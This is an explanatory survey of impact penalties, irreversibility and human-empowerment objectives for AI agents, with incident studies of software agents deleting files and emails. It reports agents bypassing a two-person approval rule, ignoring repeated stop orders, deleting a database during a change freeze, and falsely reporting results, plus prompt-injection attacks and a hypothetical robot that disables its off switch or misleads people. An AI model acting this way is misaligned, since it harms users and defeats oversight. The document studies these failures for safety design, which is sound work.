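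The result is less clear if irreversible harm begins only after a delay. Fisher and Hanemann show that the prospect of learning can then favour either choice, because people who put off acting can still use information that arrives during the delay. They expect the more flexible choice to benefit more from information in most cases, but call this an empirical question.

A recycle bin creates a delay of this kind for a software agent. Suppose the agent's equivalent of developing the land is deleting a file, which stays in the bin for thirty days. There is a 50% chance that a correction arrives in that time, and a further 10% chance that it arrives later but before anyone needs the file. Waiting is worth 6 + 2 × 0.6 = 7.2. Deleting now is worth 8, because the agent can restore the file after an early correction. The right charge is 0.2, for corrections that arrive after the file has left the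 bin. Treating the deletion as final would raise the charge to 1.2.

### Charging an agent that already expects correction

An agent that plans for its own correction already values waiting at $6 + 2c$, so adding the tax would make it too cautious. The tax would have the same effect on a planner who already expects the news.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, object to impact penalties for a related reason. They have in mind an agent that can go on learning what people want while it works. An ordinary penalty takes no account of this learning, so it discourages the agent from starting any plan with a large impact. They would prefer the agent to start and then pause when it is about to destroy an option. Their rule is to choose the action with the highest value of

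$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)$$

where $Q$ is the long-run value of the action for the task, calculated without any penalty. The impact is the average drop in what the agent could achieve for the goals people might have.

Suppose a robot is clearing an attic, a job worth 5. It can put everything back except an unlabelled trunk, which it would have to take to the dump for a penalty of 8. If the penalty is part of the reward, the whole job is worth 5 − 8 = −3 and the robot never starts. Under the other rule, it clears the rest of the attic, because those steps have no impact, and stops at the trunk. It can then ask the owner, but if nobody answers, the attic stays half cleared.

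Few agents plan perfectly for correction. According to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the existing algorithms for acting under an uncertain reward are slow and work only where the agent doesn't have to protect its options. The version with a constant chance of correction is much easier to solve than the general problem, which is one reason Turner and colleagues used it. A tax can therefore be a useful approximation if the designer knows what the agent already takes into account. This is harder to know with a language model, which may avoid deleting a file because it expects the user to object. A full charge on top of that caution would be too high, but the designer can't easily tell by how much.

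### One weight for many cases

In the land example, the right charge is the chance of a timely correction, times the chance that the correction shows the step was wrong, times the loss if it was. An impact penalty multiplies a deviation measure by λ, and most deviation measures contain only part of this information, or none of it.

Suppose two agents each take an irreversible step with a deviation of 0.5 and the same stakes as in the land example. One has an owner who checks its work every day, so $c$ is 0.9 and the right charge is 1.8. The other works unsupervised, so $c$ is 0.1 and the right charge is 0.2. The first agent needs a λ of 3.6 and the second needs 0.4. The same difference can arise within a single job if the owner checks only some of the agent's work.

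The extra penalty for irreversibility should also be zero when no new information could change the decision. Deleting an empty temporary file needs no extra penalty, because nobody will ever want it back. Deleting a company's only customer list needs none either if everyone already knows that the company must keep it. The total penalty for deleting the list should still be very large, but all of it should be for ordinary damage.

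The rate also changes with the amount of damage. In Graham-Tomasi's 1985 paper, the planner can develop any share of the land, so the right tax per acre is the expected later loss from developing one more acre, which depends on how much land is already developed. Similarly, the penalty for deleting the second-to-last copy of a file should differ from the penalty for deleting the last.

The 2022 model's formula comes closer than most penalties because it measures the loss for each goal people might have and averages the results. But it still uses a single $p$ for everything the agent does.

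### Pricing actions as an insurer would

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a 2026 paper by Hao-Hsuan Chen, proposes pricing each action separately. It is mainly a mathematical proposal for software that would check an agent's actions before carrying them out.

Under its definition, an action has a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes an external record or commitment that a contract lists in advance, unless the agent could freely undo the change at once. Such a change counts even if the task required it, so a payment that the user requested is a side effect.

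The comparison with doing nothing determines only whether an action needs a price. To set the price, the software compares the action with a *safe default*, a less committing version that the contract fixes beforehand. The safe default for sending an email is to save a draft, and for deleting a table it is to log the proposed deletion. If $L$ is the loss at the end, the price is

$$\rho(L \mid \text{action}) - \rho(L \mid \text{safe default})$$

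where ρ is a measure of risk that can give bad outcomes extra weight. For a 1% chance of losing 100, the average loss is 1. The paper's standard measure gives about 18 if its risk setting is 0.05. If the price comes out negative, the agent pays nothing but gets no refund.

The paper proves several properties of this scheme, each under stated assumptions:

- **Splitting doesn't help:** an agent pays the same total for one refund of 500 as for five refunds of 100, if the contract counts them together.
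- **The budget holds:** if the software works from valid upper estimates of the prices and blocks any action that the remaining budget can't cover, the total of the true prices is very likely to stay within the budget.
- **Irreversible risk has a positive price:** this applies if an action can cause an extra loss that no later action can fully remove, and the risk measure registers that loss.

The last result resembles the economists' argument but doesn't depend on learning. An action that adds a risk of permanent loss gets a larger penalty than one that doesn't, and this would be true even if everyone knew all the probabilities and expected no new information. The result supports penalizing irreversible damage, but it gives no reason for an extra penalty beyond that. The paper also doesn't claim that its penalties improve an agent's behaviour overall. If there is no safer way to do a task,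 the agent may refuse it.

In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) tests the scheme on database changes, customer refunds, and recorded shop and airline tasks from τ-bench. The software sorts actions into seven classes, from reading data to making commitments to outsiders, and each class has its own safe default. The budget needed for the software to release half of the agent's authority ranged from 289 to 6,457, a factor of 22. This variation fits the argument against a single λ, although Chen's budgets measure something different from penalty weights.

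In a live test on a database, the software prevented losses with all three language models at a low budget. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software tends to refuse risky actions when the budget is low. The models differed in how many further actions they proposed after a refusal.

Some of the safe defaults make it more likely that a correction arrives in time, an effect the price leaves out. When the software turns a large refund into a draft for approval, a person sees it before the money leaves. In the land example, this would raise $c$, the chance of a timely correction.

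## Whose options count, and which

Before a designer can penalize an agent for an irreversible change, someone has to decide what counts as undoing a change. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, illustrates the difficulty with a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge, and the quickest way across is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool.

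Armstrong imagines a robot kicking three buckets of water into a pool. Only the first kick is harmless, because that bucket holds ordinary water and people care only about having a bucketful, which the robot can replace by dipping the bucket in the pool. The second holds water that someone has carefully balanced for an industrial process, and restoring the exact balance of salts takes a lot of work. The third holds the last bath water of a beloved husband who has died. Here people care about the particular molecules, and nobody can recover them.

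A robot can't simply go round every bucket, because almost any action destroys something that some conceivable goal would value. If it avoided all such losses, it would do nothing. Armstrong concludes that a measure of irreversibility needs at least some information about what people want.

### Weights on states and goals

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Krakovna replied that impact penalties already allow two adjustments. The designer can lower the penalty weight λ when the task is important, for example if the robot is crossing the pool to put out a fire. The designer can also give some states or goals more weight than others in the deviation measure.

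Suppose losing the contents of a bucket counts as a deviation of 0.5, so that with λ at 10 the penalty for kicking it is 5. The robot won't kick the bucket to take a shortcut worth 1, but it will if that is the only way to reach a fire in time and doing so is worth 100. It behaves the same way whether the bucket holds tap water or the bath water. If the designer gives the tap water a weight of 0.1, its penalty falls to 0.5 and the robot takes the shortcut, while the penalty for the bath water stays at 5. But the designer has then judged that the bath water matters ten times as much as the tap water, and a general penalty was meant to avoid value judgements of this kind.

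Krakovna accepts that a penalty can include information about human preferences, as long as it needs less of it than teaching the agent everything people value would. Armstrong agrees, and adds that people with very different values can still agree on what counts as a low impact. Their remaining question is how much of this information a penalty needs and where it comes from.

Some of it might come from the world. Another commenter, Michael Cohen, argued that for most goals another bucket of the same mixture is as good as the original, so the loss is roughly the effort of making the mixture again. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) might then penalize losing the industrial solution more than losing tap water, without asking anyone. This doesn't help with the bath water, which is easy to replace for every goal except keeping that particular water. Krakovna suggested inferring the weights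 from the starting state, as Shah and colleagues did with Alice's vase. That could work if the robot had evidence that someone had taken trouble to keep the bucket.

Without weights, things that nobody cares about may dominate the measure. Krakovna has called this the most serious concern about impact penalties, with the positions of air molecules as an example. Suppose the state of a room includes the positions of ten specks of dust, and crossing the room permanently moves each of them. With no discount and equal weights, crossing the room gives a relative reachability penalty of 0.999, the same as breaking ten vases. Breaking a vase on the way adds less than 0.0005, compared with 0.5 if the state leaves out the dust.

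A robot that couldn't perceive dust or air molecules wouldn't count them. But limiting its senses to what people notice would also hide a poisonous gas from it. Krakovna thinks it may be impossible to design a useful penalty that contains no information about human values.

In the same discussion, Turner disagreed about the penalty's purpose, writing that AUP hardly depends on whether anyone can literally reverse an action. It is meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want. Even random goals can serve this purpose, because more power helps an agent achieve almost any of them. However, the bath water has almost no effect on the robot's power, so a penalty with this purpose gives the robot's owner little protection.

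### Turner's argument against measuring the world

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner (2019) argues that people judge an event's importance by how much it changes their ability to get what they want, not by how much it changes the world. Rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would be an enormous physical change but would make no difference to us. Losing your sight or being locked in a room would be a disaster, even though far less matter would change.

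Another argument starts from the fact that people can change their minds about what the world is made of. Someone who receives a $20,000 bonus feels much the same about it whether or not they know any physics. But a person who learns that everything consists of particles may briefly wonder whether love exists and be unsure what matters. Turner argues that this confusion shouldn't affect their sense of importance if that sense came from a fixed description of the world.

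Turner considers the proposal that impact could be the loss of reachable states, weighted by how much people care about each, and replies that this is the same theory "with extra steps". With the right weights, Krakovna's approach would then agree with Turner's attainable utility. Turner explains what the weights should represent, but not how a designer can find them.

In the comments on the post, riceissa pointed out that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to calculate its impact on people, and asked what the theory would add to safety once the AI had that understanding. Matthew Barnett replied that small mistakes may matter less in a penalty than in a goal. An AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal might cause a catastrophe, but one that protects people's ability to achieve slightly wrong goals may also protect their ability to achieve the right ones. The small grid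 experiments with random goals give this some support.

John Wentworth raised a harder objection, which is that what people want depends on their own picture of the world, and that picture may include things that don't exist. Some people, for instance, want ghosts to be happy. An AI that preserves how well these people *expect* to do can succeed by deception, as long as it leaves them some way of convincing themselves that the ghosts are happy. If the AI instead preserves how well they can *actually* do, it's unclear what that means when there are no ghosts.

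Turner accepted the objection and added another case. A driver is about to realize that the road ends at a cliff, which would lower the driver's estimate of what they can still achieve. An AI protecting that estimate would distract the driver from noticing the cliff. Turner conceded that the theory isn't precise enough to use directly as an AI's objective. AUP tries to avoid the problem by penalizing changes in the agent's own power, so that the agent doesn't obstruct people, though it won't go out of its way to help them.

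Rafael Harth suspected that nobody can measure impact properly without a formal account of qualia, meaning what experiences feel like. Harth gave no argument, but the hospital power cut lends the suspicion some support, since the harm was how that hour felt to the patients. A designer could include freedom from pain among people's goals without a theory of experience, as long as the patients can report their pain. Newborns can't, so their pain would have to be detected another way.

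### The agent's options and everyone else's

AUP measures the agent's ability partly because it is much easier to calculate than other people's. Suppose a robot locks the pantry and keeps the key. The robot can easily unlock it, so relative reachability shows almost no loss, but the family can't get at the food. If the robot then gives the family its only key, the family gains options and the robot is penalized for losing some. AUP also penalizes gains in ability, so it might penalize locking the pantry if the lock helped the robot keep food that the family would otherwise have eaten, but the penalty would be for the robot's gain rather than the family's loss.

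Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make the same criticism of both measures and propose measuring people's power instead. Most earlier work on this idea uses *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the *channel capacity* between someone's actions and what they later perceive. This is the most information, in bits, that their choice of action could carry to the result. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results they can choose between.

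Suppose a woman stands in a hall with two doors, one to the garden and one to the library. She can reach either place, so she has one bit of empowerment. If a robot bricks up the garden door and opens a new door to the coal cellar, she still has one bit, even though she can no longer reach the garden. The same problem arose when an agent replaced a vase with a bowl.

Empowerment can also favour options that are no use to anyone. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can either help with the goals or give the person a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 choices a step and 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the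 robot's help, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot maximizing empowerment would therefore provide the switches, and the person could achieve none of the goals.

Another possible measure is how much the outcome reveals about what the person wanted, but this can stay the same when the person can no longer get it. Suppose a lift goes to the chosen floor nine times in ten and otherwise stays where it is. If someone swaps the wires for two floors, an observer who knows about the swap can still work out which floor each passenger wanted. In an example with this structure, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate 0.9 bits of information both before and after the swap, although passengers go from getting what they want 90% of the time to never getting it.

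A designer can restrict empowerment to the things that matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select which parts of the future state count. With a suitable sensor, the useless switches would add nothing to empowerment. Choosing the sensor takes the same kind of information as choosing Krakovna's weights.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

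Heitzig and Potham start from goals. Let $C_h(s,g)$ be the chance that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ from state $s$ if they wanted to, reduced for any delay. It comes from a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. The person's power is

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(s,g)^2$$

On this measure, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore gives reliable options more weight. The useless switches get the lowest possible score because they leave every goal out of reach.

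But the woman in the hall still has one bit after the robot replaces the garden with the cellar. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires that only the chances of reaching the goals matter, not which goals they are. They say a designer could instead weight each goal by an estimate of how likely the person is to have it, and update the estimate over time.

Their method must also combine different people's power. With one natural setting, each person adds $2^{-I}$ to a total that the robot tries to keep low. Two people with one bit each add ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away the first person's only choice, that person alone adds 1, so the total stays above 1 however much power the second person gains. The robot therefore can't justify taking someone's last choice by giving somebody else more power.

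Heitzig and Potham calculate how such a robot would behave in simple cases. It would sometimes ask people to confirm an irreversible order, in case the order was a mistake. If people make mistakes 10% of the time and lose 1% of an outcome's value for each step of delay, it would wait for one confirmation and then obey. It would usually let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently end its help. It might also mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs helped them achieve more. This is similar to Wentworth's worry, except that the deception would raise people's actual success.

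An earlier version has worked in a very small test. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trained a robot in a grid where a locked door kept a person from their goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The person's goal was one of many squares behind the same door, so the robot didn't have to choose between options.

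### Helping one person at another's expense

When several people share a space, giving one of them more options can take options from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant trained only to help the user. In 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander's empowerment was lower than it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

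Both extremes occurred when the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts, and one that maximized the user's empowerment did so in 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as a nuisance and froze the bystander to stop them. The second estimated the user's options by assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

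These percentages depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped behind a box that the assistant never moved. This counts as a loss because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. It would not count as a loss if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. Giving both people equal weight was a choice, and the researchers point out that there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

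### Language models that leave choices to people

Researchers have begun to train language-model assistants with similar aims. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses *effective empowerment*, which measures the influence of the actions people actually take, rather than all the actions they could take. The aim is to help people reach the states they want without having to work out what those states are.

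*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to coding assistants. The method cuts off an existing program at a random point and trains the assistant to continue it only as far as the text is predictable. A second language model estimates the total probability of the continuation, which ends when that probability falls below a threshold. The assistant therefore learns to fill in routine code and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

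In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of the code they had accepted. However, it made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other, and its suggestions were about half as long. The programmers may have preferred it only because it interrupted them less. The study supports leaving decisions to people, but the method measures how predictable the next words are, which is at best a rough upper limit on empowerment.

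*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of AI assistants, defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their own actions. Its results suggest that supporting this agency is in tension with the usual training to follow instructions.

### What an option is worth

Economists value a door by what someone may want from the room behind it. Suppose the rooms have the same values as the choices in the wild land example. To the woman in the hall, the library is worth 6 and the cellar is worth 1. The garden will be worth 10 if the weather is good and 0 if it's bad. Good and bad weather are equally likely, and she will find out which it is before she chooses.

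| Doors available | Empowerment, in bits | Expected value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Garden and library | 1 | 8 |
| Library and cellar | 1 | 6 |
| Garden, library and cellar | 1.58 | 8 |

Replacing the garden with the cellar leaves her 2 worse off but doesn't change her empowerment. Adding the cellar to the other two rooms raises her empowerment but is worth nothing to her, because she would never choose it. Relative reachability would count the loss of the garden, but with equal weights it would penalize a robot as much for bricking up the cellar door as for bricking up the garden door.

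The future-task reward that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 is closer to the economic view, because it includes the chance that someone will want each task done. Their experiments gave every task the same chance and reward, which would again make the garden and the cellar count equally. A designer could vary both, perhaps based on what people usually ask for.

The bath water would still be a problem, because its owner may never have asked anyone to do anything with it. Its quasi-option value is also zero, because the owner already knows they want to keep it. The penalty for kicking over the bucket should be large because the owner would lose something they love. The robot can know this only if someone tells it or it finds other evidence of what the water means to them.

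## Deletions, leaks and outages caused by software agents

Grid worlds contain only the kinds of harm that a researcher thought to include. Agents that work with real files, accounts and servers have caused other kinds, so their failures are a harder test of what a penalty should measure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In one incident from 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to the live system. It took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent.

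As with the power cut on the hospital ward, final-state scoring gives no penalty once the service is back, and trajectory scoring penalizes all thirteen hours. Lost-option scoring gives a small penalty if it uses a discount. With a discount of 0.99 per hour, a service that takes thirteen hours to restore loses about 12% of its reachability.

Permanent deletion is easier to detect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that destroyed irreplaceable personal documents. The documents are missing at the end and nobody can get them back, so final-state scoring and lost-option scoring both penalize the agent. Trajectory scoring does too, if the designer has listed deletion as a harm or continues the sum after the agent finishes.

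Suppose an agent sends its owner's password to a stranger. The owner can still use the account, and comparing the files before and after shows no difference. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives almost no penalty because the agent can still achieve its goals as well as before. Final-state and lost-option scoring can detect the leak only if the state records whether an outsider knows the password. With that record, the final state differs from the baseline, and the agent can't return to a state in which the stranger never learned the password. Trajectory scoring needs a rule against sending secrets, which is fairly easy to write because the designer can name the forbidden action.

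If a software agent leaks a password to a stranger, the owner can change the password and make the stranger's copy useless. This protects the account from then on, but the stranger may already have read what was in it. A leaked medical record can't be made useless in this way.

| Failure | Final state | Trajectory | Lost options |
|---|---|---|---|
| File deleted, no backup | Penalized | Penalized if deletion counts as a harm | Penalized |
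| File deleted, backup exists | Penalized until someone restores it | Penalized for the time without the file | Small penalty, or none without a discount |
| Password leaked | Penalized only if the state records who knows it | Penalized if a rule covers secrets | Penalized only if the state records who knows it |
| Outage, later fixed | No penalty | Penalized | Small penalty, or none without a discount |

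### Reports of agents misusing files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to a user's files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers report faults in software. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

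Harm was confirmed in 158 of the reports. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. The figures below cover the 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks, except those that lacked the relevant information.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote files | 44% |
| | Deleted files | 39% |
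| | Leaked secrets | 17% |
| Did the harm reach beyond the project? | Yes | 42% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily | 31% |
| | With substantial effort | 29% |
| | Only in part | 17% |
| | Not at all | 23% |

Overwriting and deletion make up 83% of the cases, and comparing files before and after would normally reveal both. But the comparison would have to cover the whole computer, because checking only the project folder would miss damage to system files or the user's other documents. As with the database deletions, a comparison made right after the damage would also treat the 31% of cases with easy recovery the same as the 40% with permanent loss.

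These shares don't show how often agents cause damage. People are more likely to post about losing a year's photographs than about restoring a file in a minute, so 40% is probably too high for an ordinary mistake. The demonstrated attacks may also have raised the share of leaks. The study covers only files, so it doesn't measure how common outages are.

A penalty that relied on the agent's own record of harm would miss most of the damage in these reports. Where a report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports that covered when it was noticed, but harm that nobody notices is rarely reported.

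Some of the failures would have been hard for the agent to predict. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the command line reads "~" as the home directory. An impact penalty consulted before acting depends on the outcomes the agent expects, and this agent expected to lose only one unwanted file. A penalty on the actual result could still teach it to write the command differently.

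### An agent that kept deleting emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. She had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". According to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, this had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room. The shortened version left out her instruction.

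The agent began trashing every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It continued, and she ran to the computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

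Mail services usually keep messages in the trash for some time. If Yue could restore hers, final-state scoring would give no penalty once she did, and lost-option scoring would give very little. But the agent had acted without permission and continued after she told it to stop. If she had approved its list, the same emails would have ended up in the trash and she would have had no complaint. To tell these cases apart, the penalty has to depend on what she had said before each deletion, which a trajectory score can do.

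The case also complicates the economic argument, in which the penalty for an irreversible step depends on the chance of a timely correction. Yue's correction had no effect, even though she sent it while the agent was still working. The chance of a useful correction therefore depends on both whether the owner is watching and whether the agent obeys.

Other users have had similar trouble. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which an agent ignored an instruction and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working text, as Yue's instruction did. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent from Replit that deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes.

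### Snapshots and rollback

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of files at one moment, and *rollback* means returning to it. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that protects people from their agents. It holds an agent's changes in a separate layer and leaves the user's real files as they were until the user accepts the changes. It also takes snapshots while the agent works, so the agent can see what each command changed and roll back if something went wrong.

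This makes an otherwise permanent deletion reversible, so most of the lost-option penalty disappears. The separate layer also makes final-state scoring more useful, because the user can compare the proposed final state with the present one before any real file changes.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In 8 of them, the agent detected the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the agent mistook the changes for part of the job, but they were still waiting in the separate layer, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less. The 11 tasks are too few to show how often agents will catch their own mistakes. They are stronger evidence that YoloFS protects the user's files, since that protection doesn't depend on the agent noticing the damage.

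Rollback can't make leaked information secret again. Suppose an agent builds a program containing a malicious component that reads the user's private login key and alters a settings file. Rolling back repairs the settings file, but if the component has already sent the key to an attacker, the attacker still has it. Similarly, restoring an earlier copy of the sender's mailbox removes a sent message from that mailbox but not from the recipient's. For this reason, YoloFS also controls access to sensitive files, so the user can refuse before the agent reads them.

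Rollback can also erase a colleague's later work, but Waghmare and Sufi tested a way to avoid this on small text files. They used a *three-way merge*, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file. The merge removed only the agent's change when the colleague had edited a different paragraph. If both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

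Even an ordinary undo command may work only in some circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from plain text boxes, while Safari restored none of it. None of the three restored unsaved text from a more elaborate editor. Whether a designer is right to label "close tab" as reversible therefore depends on the browser and the page.

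### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule for when an agent may act alone:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed beforehand |
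| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without explicit permission |

A change qualifies as R1 only if it is kept from outsiders, someone has recorded the earlier state in full, and the agent has the authority to restore that state without another person's help. Saving a copy of a private file before changing it can therefore bring the change into R1, but a disclosure stays in R4 even if there is a backup. The classifier assigns R4 to any tool that isn't on the list and has no trustworthy description.

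Class R3 also includes changes to access, passwords, service availability and physical objects, so an agent would have to ask before causing an outage even if it could end it quickly. The scheme therefore measures more than reversibility, which alone would make a short outage look almost harmless.

Like the scores in *POLAR*, the classes don't measure the amount of damage, and Waghmare and Sufi say the classes don't replace a judgement of severity.

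A list of 536 tools that language-model agents can use puts 115 of the 203 tools that change something in class R4. These labels are drafts. Sufi, one of the researchers who drew up the list, reviewed a sample of 150 tools with suggestions from an AI. Of the 148 that received a rating, 75 got the same class as on the list, 67 a higher one and 6 a lower one. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

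Waghmare and Sufi also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the runs included hidden instructions from an attacker. In 29 successful attacks, the researchers could identify the action that had carried out the attack. They then counted how often three different rules would have made the agent stop and ask:

| Rule | Attacks caught, out of 29 | Questions in 1,209 normal runs |
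|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask according to whether an action reads or writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ask according to reversibility class | 29 | 1,904 |

The classes caught all 11 of the extra attacks only because a visit to a web page counted as a possible leak. A web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site, so the program put web visits in R4 once the agent had read any data. When the researchers treated these visits as ordinary reading, the number caught fell back to 18.

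Reversibility classes could spare people from approving harmless changes, but in this test the agent would have asked roughly 1.6 questions per normal run under either of the last two rules. Saving copies beforehand removed only one question across all the normal runs. The benefit came entirely from catching leaks, which rollback can't repair. Because the test only replayed old records, it doesn't show how users would have answered or how much harm the questions would have prevented.

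### Training a model on what its tools do

A designer can also try to teach the agent which actions need permission. *Small agents should know what their tools do*, by Alexander Kovalenko and Artem Redchych, does this in a simulated office where an agent manages contacts, a calendar, email and a task list. Each tool has a label:

- **Pure:** it calculates something without looking at the office's data.
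- **Read:** it looks at data without changing it.
- **Write:** it makes a change that someone can correct later.
- **Destructive:** it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money.

Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, although it adds only one message to the mailbox. A score based on changed records would treat sending the email much like saving a draft.

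An agent passes a task only if it reaches the goal, changes nothing unrelated and follows three rules. It must get the user's confirmation before any destructive action, read data before changing it, and never repeat an action if doing so would have a second effect, such as sending the same email twice. The test therefore combines all three views, because it checks the final state and the agent's conduct, and one of its rules applies only to actions the agent can't undo.

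Before training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in 498 tasks. It asked before about two thirds of the deletions but rarely before sending. It also changed something unrelated in 10% of the tasks. Training on examples of correct behaviour removed these violations and raised the success rate from 53% to 99%. Part of that increase came from asking permission, because a task with an unconfirmed deletion counted as a failure even if the agent reached the goal.

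Training raised the model's success from 74% to 83% in a simulated online shop it had never seen, but much of its habit of asking for confirmation did not carry over to the shop's tools. In training it had seen the tools' names without their labels, so it had learned to ask before using particular tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions made only a small difference. An agent trained to ask before deleting a calendar event may therefore still place an order without asking.

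Kovalenko and Redchych also tried to make bad actions less likely, such as deleting something when the agent should have asked. This worked no better than giving the model the same amount of extra training on good examples. The method adjusts the probability of written examples, whereas an impact penalty changes the reward for the agent's own actions, so the result is only weak evidence about impact penalties. It does suggest that a designer who wants an agent to ask should train it on examples of asking.

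### What developers' written rules judge

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed "controlling side effects", staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same idea to agents that must fill in details missing from their instructions.

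In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The boundaries apply to conduct, so crossing one is wrong even if no damage follows. Foreseeable consequences could include both temporary outages and permanent deletions, but the phrase doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

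Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over "strict rules and decision procedures", and mostly sets out factors for the model to weigh. These factors work more like a penalty that a valuable task can outweigh than like a ban, but the model has to work out their weight in each case. The document is central to training, though Anthropic warns that the model's behaviour may not always match it.

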